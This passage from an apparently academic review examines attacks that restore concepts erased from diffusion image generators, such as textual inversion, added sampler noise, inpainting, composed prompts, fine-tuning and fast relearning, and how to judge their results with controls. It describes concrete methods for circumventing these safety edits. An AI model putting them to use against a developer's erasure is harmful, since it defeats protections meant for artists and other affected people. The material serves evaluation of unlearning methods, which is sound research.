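2. Choose the 5,000 tokens by their similarity to the pictures, as Chefer and colleagues did, because the new things have no established names.
3. Train one readable vector and one unrestricted vector for each new thing on the original model, and for churches and garbage trucks on the erased models. Repeat the readable version with 500 tokens, and with the penalty that makes the top fifty words dominate.
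4. Ask people who don't know the origin of the pictures whether each shows the right thing, and ask others whether the word lists describe it.

The erased models that Chen and colleagues attacked, including ones with churches and garbage trucks erased, are already available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in siyich's collection *Unlearned (concept-erased) diffusion checkpoints*. For styles, one could run the same attack on the generator that Ren and colleagues trained only on photographs, using the vocabulary of that generator's own text encoder.

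If readable vectors produce the new concepts about as often as the erased ones, and the word lists look just as sensible, then "dumpster" and "landfill" are not evidence of residual knowledge. If instead unrestricted vectors work for both but readable ones work only for the erased concepts, then the restriction would be blocking much of what could be learned from the pictures, and SubAttack would be a better test for residual knowledge than concept inversion.

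## Recovery without an optimised input, and why some erased models resist

The same attack succeeds on some erased models and almost never on others. If the optimised vector supplied the whole concept, it should work on any generator that draws well, however it was edited. Lu and colleagues ran textual inversion on models from seven erasure methods, covering ten object classes and three painters (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). They used 100 pictures per concept and 3,000 steps for every model. To see how each edit affected the rest of the generator, they also prompted each model for the twelve concepts it was still supposed to draw. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept.

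| Method | Erased concept, by name | Erased concept, textual inversion | Other concepts, by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

The vector was the same size in every row, so its capacity can't explain a spread from 0.6 to 71.2 percent. The difference must come from the weights. On the recovery view, some edits removed more than others. However, the last column has a correlation of about 0.92 with the textual-inversion column, which supports the teaching view's reply that damaged generators are harder to teach.

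Still, the damage would have to reduce recovery far more than it reduces accuracy on other concepts. That accuracy is less than a third lower after gradient ascent than after UCE, while textual inversion succeeds less than a hundredth as often. Damage is even harder to use as an explanation for the two versions of ESD, which draw other concepts about equally well, yet inversion works twice as often on ESD-x as on ESD-u. Loss of related concepts might explain that difference, since ESD-u, unlike ESD-x, also removed parts of Van Gogh's style from other painters' pictures. The ESD comparison therefore counts against the teaching view but not against the rebuilding view.

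The damage explanation could be tested by running textual inversion for an unerased concept, such as golf balls, on a model that had churches erased by gradient ascent. If inversion also fails for golf balls, the model no longer responds to new vectors in general. The preprint by Lu and colleagues outlines a related measurement, inverting whatever the model now draws in place of the erased concept, but gives no results for it.

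### Zeros that are hard to read

The attack by Pham and colleagues was just as uneven across classes. On Forget-Me-Not models, it brought back parachutes in 93.4 percent of images and gas pumps in 80.4 percent, but chain saws in 0.2 percent and churches and English springers in none. On Selective Amnesia models, it brought back French horns in 87.0 percent of images and chain saws in 2.0 percent. The same attack produced churches in more than 80 percent of images on both ESD and UCE models, so churches are not too hard for a vector to convey.

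Each figure comes from a separately edited model, and the church model may just have been broken, so the figures don't establish that Forget-Me-Not destroyed the concept of a church but only hid that of a parachute. The developers of Forget-Me-Not had published training scripts only for people's likenesses, so Pham and colleagues trained the object models themselves with that code, and they don't report what else those models could generate. If each figure also depends on a single vector, one failed optimisation would be enough to produce a zero.

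Negative prompts provide a much clearer case. They leave every weight of the generator unchanged, so the model has lost nothing, yet ordinary textual inversion failed there as well. A negative prompt replaces the guidance formula's usual empty-prompt prediction with the prediction for the concept's name, so guidance amplifies the difference between the predictions for the new vector and the name. If the vector represents the concept perfectly, this difference is zero and there is nothing to amplify. The attack worked only after Pham and colleagues trained the vector against the sampler's combined prediction.

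### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

Lu and colleagues explain the differences between methods with two mechanisms, which they call guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Avoidance changes how the model responds to the prompt, so that "church" steers the sampler towards something else, though the model may still be able to generate churches. Removal makes churches unlikely whatever the prompt. The prompt still steers the sampler towards where churches used to be, but the sampler ends at a nearby image that isn't a church. In the notation that Pham and colleagues used for input filtering, avoidance lowers $P_\theta(x\mid y)$ for certain prompts $y$, and removal lowers $P_\theta(x)$.

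The two mechanisms should differ in what the model generates in place of the erased concept. Lu and colleagues generated 25 pictures per concept at successive strengths of erasure and tracked their average CLIP embedding. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on a consistent substitute. The ESD models generated more varied pictures, similar to those a model generates without a prompt.

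That contrast may reflect the training objectives more than what the weights retain. ESD builds its target around the prediction for an empty prompt, so we would expect varied pictures. A UCE edit that gave "garbage truck" the keys and values of "car" would produce cars very consistently, even though it leaves the rest of the U-Net untouched. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can also yield consistent substitutes, so they rely on a set of probes, several of which optimise no input.

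### Adding noise

The simplest of these makes the sampler more random. After each denoising step, the sampler adds fresh noise to the latent:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{\left|1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\eta\sigma_t^2\right|}\;\epsilon_\theta+\eta\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $\hat z_0$ is the network's current estimate of the finished latent, $\epsilon$ is the fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets its usual amount. Ordinary samplers keep $\eta$ between 0 and 1, but Lu and colleagues raised it as high as 1.85. The prompt is still the concept's name. If the edit only steers the sampler away from the concept, the added noise might let the sampler reach it again.

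Success rose from 3.6 to 30.7 percent on ESD-x, from 1.0 to 27.7 percent on ESD-u and from 4.4 to 21.9 percent on UCE. It stayed at 2.7 percent after gradient ascent and 1.1 percent on STEREO. For some prompts, the probe produced a church where textual inversion had failed. Noise contains no information about churches, so these results appear to provide the evidence needed to support the recovery view.

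However, each result is the best of 24 images. Lu and colleagues combined six values of $\eta$ with four scalings of the noise, and let CLIP pick the image that best matched the concept. If every image had an independent 3.6 percent chance of success, a batch of 24 would contain at least one success

$$1-(1-0.036)^{24}\approx 59\%$$

of the time, with no extra noise whatsoever. The real figure would be lower, because successes cluster in certain classes and prompts and because CLIP doesn't always pick the image that the classifier would accept. But selection alone could conceivably produce the whole rise.

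Lu and colleagues also tried ordinary random samplers without the extra noise, and these already reached about 20 percent on ESD-x and 17 to 18 percent on UCE. If those figures come from single images, most of the gain came from giving up the deterministic sampler, which would be a remarkable weakness in the edit. If they too are the best of several images, selection may again be responsible. Shi and colleagues allowed the noise probe one image per prompt, on 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. They used only prompts and seeds with which the erased model had failed to draw the concept. The probe succeeded in 4 percent of cases overall, 9 percent for objects and none for artistic styles. Random changes to the network's activations succeeded in 4 percent of object cases, so the probe's advantage there was only about 5 percentage points.

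A matched baseline would generate 24 images from the same erased model with its usual sampler and different seeds, then use CLIP to select among them in the same way. This would take little compute. If the extra noise still did better, that would be strong evidence against the teaching view, since picking one image out of 24 conveys at most 4.6 bits about the concept.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise gives the erased concept a positive probability of appearing. This doesn't help show that the concept survived erasure, because the proof assumes that weak traces of it remain. Also, with noise added at every step, any picture has a positive probability under any model, including one never trained on the concept.

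### Handing the model part of a picture

Other probes give the erased model a starting point. In diffusion completion, the original model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model performs the rest. UCE models generated the erased concept in 42.7 percent of cases after 5 steps and 62.1 percent after 10. RECE models, which had generated it in only 7.2 percent of cases under UnlearnDiffAtk, did so in 36.5 and 45.4 percent, respectively. The rate for STEREO rose from 3.2 to 21.2 percent, and the rate for gradient ascent only from 1.1 to 3.2 percent.

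The earlier objection applies in full here. The original model used everything it had learned about churches to arrange the 16,384 numbers in the half-finished latent. After ten steps the outline of a building is probably in place, and any competent denoiser might be able to finish the image, much as the model trained only on dogs could regenerate churches from suitable seeds. The jump for STEREO between 5 and 10 steps is what we would expect if the recovered churches came mainly from the supplied latent rather than the weights.

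Inpainting gives the model even more information about the concept. Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture of the concept, 19 percent of its area, and asked the model to fill it in. The classifier judged the whole picture, so it could recognise most garbage trucks by what remained visible. Every erased model scored between 61.7 and 69.1 percent, against 77.7 for the original. Gradient ascent scored lowest, and Lu and colleagues describe its fillings as barely meaningful. A CLIP score for the covered square alone is a fairer measure, but ESD-u scores lower on it than gradient ascent (23.9 against 24.8), which doesn't fit the division into avoiders and destroyers.

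The researchers were surprised by one inpainting result, in which a task-vector model that had resisted textual inversion completed *The Starry Night* recognisably. But a model needs less information about Van Gogh to continue swirls from the edge of a hole than to generate them from scratch.

In the conference version of their work, Lu and colleagues added a probe that uses a small classifier, trained on latents, to recognise the erased concept. At every step, the classifier's gradient pushes the latent towards the concept. This revived concepts even in models that had withstood other probes. But the classifier has itself learned what a church looks like, so on the teaching view its guidance counts as teaching.

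Directions taken from the original model's activations raise the same problem. Shi and colleagues found that their directions could produce a concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, so the directions themselves evidently supply much of the concept. In a new test with the procedure fixed beforehand, a direction for cats succeeded on a UCE model in 7 of 48 images (15 percent), down from 76 percent in the earlier experiment, which is their best-known result. The random control again scored zero.

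### Composed prompts

A cleverly worded request supplies far less than a picture does. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, use no example pictures, no optimisation and no access to the weights. They rely on the fact that a sampler can follow several prompts at once, by adding or subtracting the guidance of each. Write $g(c)$ for the guidance of a prompt $c$, the difference it makes to the predicted noise multiplied by the guidance scale. To get a zebra from a model with zebras erased, they add this to the guidance for the user's own prompt:

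$$g(\text{a cake in the shape of zebra})-g(\text{a cake})$$

The first prompt mentions the zebra in a sentence far from the ones the edit targeted. Subtracting the second takes the cake back out.

Petsiuk and Saenko explain why this might work with a simple model of erasure. They write the erased model's guidance as a mixture of $y_0$, the response that the edit prescribes, and $g^*$, the guidance of the original model:

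$$g(c)=\lambda(c)\,y_0+(1-\lambda(c))\,g^*(c)$$

The share $\lambda$ is near 1 at the concept's name. They suppose that it fades with distance from the name, because the training objective covers little else, and that it would be nearly zero for prompts about cakes. If guidance is also additive, so that the guidance for "zebra cake" is the guidance for "zebra" plus the guidance for "cake", the subtraction leaves the original model's guidance for "zebra". The two conditions are somewhat in tension, since additivity holds only for some prompts and may not hold at the distances where the edit fades.

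Petsiuk and Saenko tested fifteen concepts, including the usual ten objects, on ESD-u, UCE and Ablating Concepts. The attacks largely overcame Ablating Concepts at its suggested 100 training steps, but were less successful after 200. On ESD-u and UCE, they multiplied the very low rate at which the erased concept appeared, and sometimes produced several images of a concept that the model had never generated when prompted for it directly. Petsiuk and Saenko present these results as graphs of CLIP scores, which may well give credit to an image that only resembles the concept, such as a striped cake.

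The experiment is valuable because it used the same templates for every concept. "A cake in the shape of" contains no information about what a zebra looks like. The name might provide a little, because the unedited text encoder may place "zebra" close enough to "striped horse" for a U-Net that never saw a zebra to draw something similar. So the result almost rules out the teaching view, but the rebuilding view remains possible.

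### Fine-tuning on pictures of something else

The result that is hardest to reconcile with the teaching view comes from an experiment that did not try to restore the erased concepts. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on random pictures from the same domain that excluded those concepts. In one task they erased automobiles, ships and birds, and in another a hundred celebrities. They call the return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". For five of their seven methods, the table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept when the prompt named it.

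| Method | Objects before | Objects after | Celebrities before | Celebrities after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2 | 99.0 | 14.4 | 95.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| SDD | 0.0 | 35.5 | 55.6 | 96.5 |
| MACE | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 39.1 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The rebuilding view could explain the results for objects. The training pictures showed other everyday objects, and training a model on trucks may make it better at generating cars. Some photographs may even have had a car in the background.

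The celebrities are different, because a model can't learn what Andrew Garfield looks like from portraits of other people. It can learn little from his name either, apart from whatever hints about his appearance the text encoder picked up. Yet after ESD and some fine-tuning on strangers, a detector recognised the erased people in 95 percent of generated portraits. It is very hard to see where a hundred particular faces could have come from except the weights. Although the fine-tuning changed those weights, it used no pictures of the erased people, so for ESD this is better evidence of residual knowledge than any successful concept inversion.

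Ordinary training barely restored the concepts that UCE had erased. This can't be because UCE removed more, since it edits so little of the U-Net, and textual inversion gets past it more often than past any other erasure method Lu and colleagues tried. Resistance to one test is therefore little evidence of resistance to another. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE's formula links the erased concept's name so directly to a broader concept, such as "a person", that ordinary training doesn't weaken the link.

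They also analyse a simplified denoiser whose weights form a single matrix $W$. Let $C$ be the set of directions that the erased concept occupies, $P_C$ the projection onto it, and $S$ the directions in which fine-tuning pushes. They prove that

$$\lVert P_C\nabla_W L_t\rVert_F\ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(S,C)}$$

where $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $S$ and $C$, and $\alpha_t$ falls as the noise increases. With any such overlap, training starts to change the weights in the concept's directions again. But the proof assumes that erasure was perfect, $P_CW=0$, so the matrix holds nothing about the concept to begin with. The same bound would apply to a never-trained model. It shows how a network could become active again in those directions, which is closer to rebuilding than to recovery, and it doesn't explain the return of a particular face.

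### Fast relearning

At the other extreme, the tester can train the concept straight back into the weights and ask how little effort it takes. *Erased or Dormant?* reports two such attacks on ESD and UCE, each of which took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. DreamBooth, with 500 steps on example pictures, raised average accuracy on ten object classes from 0.5 to 47.0 percent for ESD and from 11.2 to 58.3 percent for UCE. The other attack runs ESD's own training with the sign turned round again, towards the target

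$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

where $c$ might be "a photo of a church" and $c^*$ "a photo of a building". After 200 steps, the ESD models reached 76.7 percent, slightly above the original's 74.9. The UCE models reached 48.8.

How to interpret the attack's success depends on which model makes the predictions in that formula. The paper's notation points to the original model, although its discussion refers to signals within the erased models. ESD trains a model to reverse the bracketed term, so if an ESD model made the predictions, that term would point away from churches, and training towards the target should do little to bring churches back. If the original model made the predictions, the attack copies the concept from that model into the erased one, and its success is no evidence of what the erased model had kept.

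The DreamBooth results have a more familiar problem, which is that DreamBooth was designed to teach models new subjects. For Caravaggio's style, it raised an ESD model's CLIP score from 0.10 to 0.97, although the original model scored only 0.23. A score that far above the original's must be partly due to the example pictures or a quirk of the measure. The training also didn't always help, and the score for golf balls on UCE fell from 68.5 to 15.0 percent. Speed could still be good evidence if the erased model relearned a concept faster than a never-trained model learned it, as Mandal and Gottwald found for faces with eyeglasses, but *Erased or Dormant?* doesn't make this comparison.

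### How much the tester supplies

The table ranks all these tests by how much information about the erased concept they give the model, starting with the least. It shows success rates in percent for ESD and, where Lu and colleagues tested it, for STEREO. The ESD figures come from different versions and classifiers, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

| Test | What the tester supplies about the concept | ESD | STEREO |
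|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on other objects | Its name, and pictures of other things | 99.0 | – |
| Composed prompts | Its name, in a fixed template | Raised (graph only) | – |
| Added noise | Its name, and a choice among 24 images (4.6 bits) | 30.7 | 1.1 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Its name, and a few optimised tokens | 21.0 | 3.7 |
| Textual inversion | One vector (at most 12,288 bits) | 65.9 | 6.3 |
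| Completion after 5 steps | A latent that the original model has begun | 37.8 | 3.2 |
| Completion after 10 steps | The same latent, further along | 54.8 | 21.2 |
| Inpainting | Four fifths of a finished picture | 69.1 | 63.8 |
| DreamBooth | Example pictures, trained into the weights | 47.0 | – |

If success depended only on how much information the tester supplies, it should rise from the top of the table to the bottom. For STEREO it roughly does. The success rate stays near zero until the tester supplies a good part of the picture, which is how a model without the concept might behave. ESD doesn't follow this pattern, since its success rate is highest in the row where the tester supplies the least.

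STEREO's low scores could come from removing the concept or from the damage the method did to the generator as a whole. The first test in the table, fine-tuning a STEREO or gradient-ascent model on pictures without the concept, might show which, because it should repair much of the general damage. If the other concepts came back to full strength and textual inversion still failed on the erased one, damage would no longer explain the failure. If the erased concept came back with the others, as a hundred celebrities did after ESD, it had been in the model all along.

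## What a successful or failed attack licenses concluding

Pham and colleagues conclude from one set of results that erasure gives a false sense of security, that the concepts persist in the erased models, and that developers were wrong to say they had removed them. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence. An attacker might get a model to draw garbage trucks even if the model kept nothing it had learned about them. It's also possible that a model keeps much of what it learned but no attack can bring it out.

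| Claim | Evidence it needs | Is a successful attack enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The erased model can draw the concept from this input | Pictures from fresh seeds that people recognise | Yes |
| Its weights hold information from training on the concept | A lower success rate on a matched never-trained model, or output that the input cannot have supplied | No |
| The concept is easier to restore than to teach to a never-trained model | The cost in both models, in bits, steps or example images | No |
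| The erasure failed its stated purpose | A statement of the purpose, and a test with the kind of access it covers | Only if the purpose was to stop people who can enter their own vectors |

### Information in the weights

Research on language models has an exact definition for the claim about the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the procedure that is supposed to remove the fact. The procedure succeeds if and only if the mutual information is zero:

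$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after the procedure would not be predictably different. For an image generator, the question is whether the erased model's weights would differ if Van Gogh had painted in thin, flat washes.

By this standard, an ESD model that matched its training target exactly would fail. With $\eta=1$ and an unchanged prediction for the empty prompt, the edit reverses the guidance for the concept's name, so anyone could type "Van Gogh", flip the sign of the guidance scale, and get back the original model's guidance. The weights must contain information about a style to steer away from it this precisely. Real ESD models only approximate the target, so flipping the sign may not work on them, but it would be easy to test and needs no example pictures.

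The definition is also strict. A faint trace that no attacker could use still makes the mutual information greater than zero, and the concept might then be as hard to restore as to teach from scratch. Finding out whether restoring it is easier therefore requires a separate comparison. Deeb and Roger object to tests that only count the training steps needed to bring knowledge back, because without a reliable baseline nobody can tell from the count whether the knowledge was hidden or gone.

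### The purpose of the erasure

Pham and colleagues quote two promises from ESD's developers, that the method would "permanently remove" concepts from the weights and would be hard to circumvent. A successful concept inversion refutes the second promise but doesn't settle whether the concept was removed from the weights. Deeb and Roger recommend that developers say which of the two goals they are aiming for, and point out that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach.

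A third purpose is to keep ordinary users from getting the concept through typed prompts. For a website that accepts only text, an attack that needs a custom vector is irrelevant. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) is more relevant to such a website. It uses language-model agents to propose ways an erased model might fail and then test them. On ESD models trained for 100 epochs, 69 percent of the proposals exposed at least one failure, and after 500 epochs 39 percent still did. The agents usually found their first failure within two attempts. If the purpose was to stop determined users from getting the concept with words, these erasures failed, whether or not the concept remains in the weights.

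### When the output matters on its own

Even if the teaching view is right and a model never trained on a style would yield just as easily, a painter who had asked for the removal of her style would still see imitations of her work. It would make little difference to her whether the style came from the weights or the vector. The vector is also small and easy to share. One person with example images and a graphics processor can make and publish it, and others only have to load it and type the placeholder word. Chen and colleagues report that concept inversion takes 11.4 seconds per picture, including training time spread over 900 pictures.

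If the attack teaches the model the concept anew, neither better erasure nor filtered training data would stop it, so the developer would have to keep the weights private, refuse vectors supplied by users, or check the generated images. The erased model would also add less to the overall risk, since the attacker could have used any other capable generator.

To matter, the output must also go beyond what the attacker put in. An untrained network can return a recognisable Van Gogh when the seed encodes one, so in a sense it can draw his style, but the attacker already had that picture. A vector from concept inversion, by contrast, produces new pictures from hundreds of different seeds.

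### How far a success should move the odds

To put numbers on the claim about the weights, say that an auditor calls an attack on a model successful if at least half of the pictures show the concept, and that the attack succeeds on 60 percent of the models that kept it. If it also succeeds on 50 percent of never-trained models, the likelihood ratio is 60 to 50, or 1.2. Starting from even odds, a success then raises the probability of residual knowledge to

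$$\frac{0.60}{0.60+0.50}\approx 55\%$$

If it succeeds on only 5 percent of never-trained models, the ratio is 12 and the probability rises to 92 percent. The same figures determine how much a failure should lower it:

| Success on never-trained models | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 5% | 92% | 30% |

All these percentages count models, whereas the published attack success rates count pictures.

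The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. UCE leaves most of the generator untouched, so one might reasonably start with a 90 percent probability that the model kept the concept. A successful attack with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises that to about 92 percent. The model probably did keep the concept, but the attack adds almost no evidence for it.

A modest number of controls would make the attack informative. The matched control with twenty concepts would supply twenty never-trained cases. If the attack failed on all of them, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even at that rate, a success would raise a 50 percent probability to 81 percent.

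### Control tasks

Language-model researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representations. A probe may be accurate because the representations encode the property or because it learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can only get them right by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

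On the language model ELMo, a probe with one hidden layer identified parts of speech with 97.3 percent accuracy, but it also got 92.8 percent of the random tags right. A linear probe was almost as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.2 percent, and got only 71.2 percent of the random tags right. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the other probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model.

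Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0 points). A ranking of erasure methods by attack success could be reversed in the same way if some edited models respond better than others to new vectors.

An auditor could run a control task for concept inversion on the erased model itself, without training a new generator. The auditor would design a few kinds of vehicle that don't exist, render thirty pictures of each in ordinary street scenes, and fit vectors to them. The attack's selectivity on that model would be its success rate for garbage trucks minus its success rate for the invented vehicles. Both rates would be low on a damaged model, which would distinguish it from a model that had lost garbage trucks in particular.

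The invented vehicles used as controls would have to be about as hard to convey as garbage trucks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly objects that Hewitt and Liang's random tags create a task that is unlike natural language and best solved by a pure memoriser. Random blobs would be a poor control for the same reason. Even good invented vehicles would only measure how much a vector can teach in general, not whether this model could rebuild a garbage truck from trucks and bins.

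*Probing via Prompting* applied a control task to a trained prefix on a frozen GPT-2, a setup much closer to textual inversion. The prefix reached 94.28 percent on parts of speech and 74.48 percent on random tags. GPT-2 can't have learned the random tags in its original training, so the prefix must have supplied them. But the prefix had 200 trainable positions and about 116,000 training examples, far more than a concept inversion uses, so we can't apply the figure to a single vector.

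Replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones reduced accuracy on the random tags to 7.66 percent, barely above the 6.58 percent from always guessing the most common tag. Someone who had used only the random network as a control would have concluded that a prefix can teach almost nothing, when it can teach a pretrained network a great deal. Xiang and colleagues' untrained control for *TINA+* has the same weakness.

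*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels. One could similarly measure elicitation from an image generator in bits.

### Testing for what the examples leave out

Deeb and Roger's experiment almost entirely avoids teaching the model the facts it is tested on. They divided a set of unrelated facts into five groups of 157, applied unlearning to all of them, then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't supply the fifth group's answers. Those can't be worked out from the other four groups, so any that come back must have been in the weights.

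For facts that Llama 3 had learned in its original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The researchers also ran the control that work on concept erasure lacks. They invented five groups of people with random birth years and took a model that had never learned any of them. After retraining on four of the groups, the model scored at most 31.2 percent on the fifth, where guessing among four answers would give 25 percent. They also built a model in which they knew the birth years were present but hidden. Unlearning had lowered its accuracy to 35 percent, and retraining raised it to 83 percent.

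The image version would fit the vector to some aspects of a concept and test for others. Van Gogh suits this test because he painted many self-portraits. An attacker could use only his landscapes and still lifes as examples, then ask for "a self-portrait in the style of $S_*$". If the erased model repeatedly draws a gaunt man with a red beard, it didn't learn his appearance from the examples, because they don't show it. Garbage trucks are less suitable, because a model given only photographs of the front and asked for the back might guess what is there if it can draw other lorries.

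1. Choose aspects that the examples don't imply, and confirm that the original model draws them when prompted with the concept's name.
2. Fit the vector on the erased model, and have people check that none of the examples shows the held-out aspect.
3. Prompt for the view or subject in which the aspect would appear, without describing it.
4. Ask people to choose which of four candidates each picture shows, so that guessing gives 25 percent.
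5. Do the same on the original model, to see whether a vector fitted to these examples brings the other aspects with it at all.
6. Run it on a never-trained model too, to measure how often the aspect appears anyway.

With this design, the size of the input matters much less. The attacker may use 64 vectors and 50,000 steps, because a larger input can only hold more of what the examples show. Fitting the examples too closely could even hurt the attack, because the vectors might then reproduce wheat fields whatever the prompt asks for. The knowledge could still come from the unedited text encoder, which may associate Van Gogh with red hair even if the U-Net does not. In that case, the result would show that the system as a whole still has knowledge of Van Gogh, but not necessarily that the part the developer edited does.

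Invented concepts would give cleaner numbers. A researcher could fine-tune a generator's U-Net on a few hundred imaginary animals, each with one of four patterns on its back, chosen at random. After erasing the animals, the researcher would fit vectors to front views and ask for the backs. The generator from before the fine-tuning serves as the never-trained model, at no extra cost. If judges identify the right pattern in a share $p$ of cases, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information that the weights hold about each animal's pattern:

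$$I\ge 2-H(p)-(1-p)\log_2 3$$

where $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. At 25 percent the bound is zero, and at 70 percent it is about 0.64 of the 2 bits. This would be a direct estimate of the quantity in Deeb and Roger's definition.

However, knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. Two of the three methods Deeb and Roger tested left a recovery rate below 35 percent on the invented birth years, close to what guessing would give. The same methods left real facts almost fully recoverable. A test on imaginary animals could therefore make an erasure method look better than it is.

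A variant closer to the original experiment would use a model with a hundred celebrities erased. The attacker would train a single vector, placed in front of each name, on portraits of fifty of them, then try it with the other fifty names. The vector could learn from these portraits how to counteract the edit, but not what the other fifty faces look like. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a similar design to bring back erased celebrities with portraits of strangers, but they changed the model's weights.

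### Why one attack scored 8 percent and 75 percent

Failed attacks can also mislead. *TINA+* reports that concept inversion succeeded in 8 percent of cases on a model trained with ESD to erase Van Gogh's style, while Chen and colleagues report 75.22 percent. Someone who had seen only the lower figure might well conclude that ESD had removed the style.

Both groups used a classifier that ranks 129 styles. Chen and colleagues counted a picture as a success if the classifier ranked Van Gogh in the top three. Xiang and colleagues appear to have required first place, because their success rates for two other attacks on the same model, 30 and 32 percent, exactly match the first-place rates that Zhang and colleagues had published. Zhang and colleagues' top-three rates were 78 and 76 percent, so the choice of criterion can change the result by more than 40 points for the same pictures.

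Ranking probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since both groups used a detector that involves no ranking for nudity. The table compares their results for concept inversion wherever they attacked the same kind of model. SPM is another erasure method.

| Erased model | *TINA* and *TINA+* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, Van Gogh | 8.0% | 75.2% |
| Forget-Me-Not, Van Gogh | 18.0% | 93.3% |
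| SPM, Van Gogh | 36.0% | 81.7% |
| ESD, nudity | 74.7% | 85.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not, nudity | 54.9% | 98.3% |
| UCE, nudity | 49.3% | 77.2% |

The average gap is 63 points for Van Gogh and 27 for nudity. The ranking criterion could account for most of the difference between those averages, which leaves a gap of perhaps 25 points to explain. The two groups used different prompts, and may also have used different example images, training settings and versions of ESD. Lu and colleagues found that inversion works twice as often on one version of ESD as on the other. Chance in the choice of prompts is not enough to explain the remaining gap. If Xiang and colleagues used the usual fifty prompts, 8 percent is four pictures, and the margin of error extends only to about 19 percent.

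Chen and colleagues' test was not easier in every respect. UnlearnDiffAtk scored 40.94 percent on their ESD model for Van Gogh, compared with the 76 percent Zhang and colleagues reported, although both groups counted the top three. Scoring both groups' pictures by both criteria would take an afternoon and show how much of the conflict comes from the ranking.

It would not settle which criterion to prefer. Zhang and colleagues introduced the top-three rule because they found first place too strict for judging style. But the looser rule also accepts more pictures made without an attack. On the Ablating Concepts model, prompts with Van Gogh's name and no attack scored 12 percent by first place and 52 percent by the top three. A style rebuilt from other post-impressionists would also pass the looser rule more easily. If a model never trained on the style scored 0 percent by first place and 70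 percent by the top three, then a first-place score of 8 percent, measured on enough pictures, would be better evidence of residual knowledge than a top-three score of 75 percent.

### What a failure is worth

A concept is gone only if no input will bring it back, and a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find such an input. *TINA* reports four attacks on a single model from which AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, had erased Van Gogh's style. Prompting4Debugging succeeded in 0 percent of cases, UnlearnDiffAtk in 2 percent, concept inversion in 44 percent and TINA itself in 70 percent. TINA's own result is weak evidence that the style survived, because the same attack scored 60 percent on an untrained network. But an auditor who had tried only Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk, which use real tokens, would have missed what concept inversion found.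 *SuMa* attributes concept inversion's advantage to its much wider search space, since it looks for a new token instead of combining existing ones.

An attack can also fail when the model has lost nothing, as ordinary textual inversion did against negative prompts. Similarly, after a language model was trained with an unlearning method called RMU, probes could not read the forgotten facts from its activations, but cleverly worded prompts could still elicit them. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning fail. By searching widely enough over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model gave.

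Some attacks fail because the model is damaged. In the few cases where Pham and colleagues' attack on a style failed, the erased models produced pictures full of artifacts.

A failed attack would be stronger evidence that the concept is gone if the auditor had first shown that the attack rarely misses. Showing this requires positive controls, which are models in which the concept is certainly present but hard to reach, like the one Deeb and Roger built. In the example with even odds, if an attack finds 60 percent of kept concepts and has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, its failure leaves a 30 percent chance of residual knowledge. If it found 95 percent of kept concepts, that chance would be 5 percent. The controls must hide the concept in the same way as the method under test, because an attack that always gets past UCE may still miss a concept hidden by another method.

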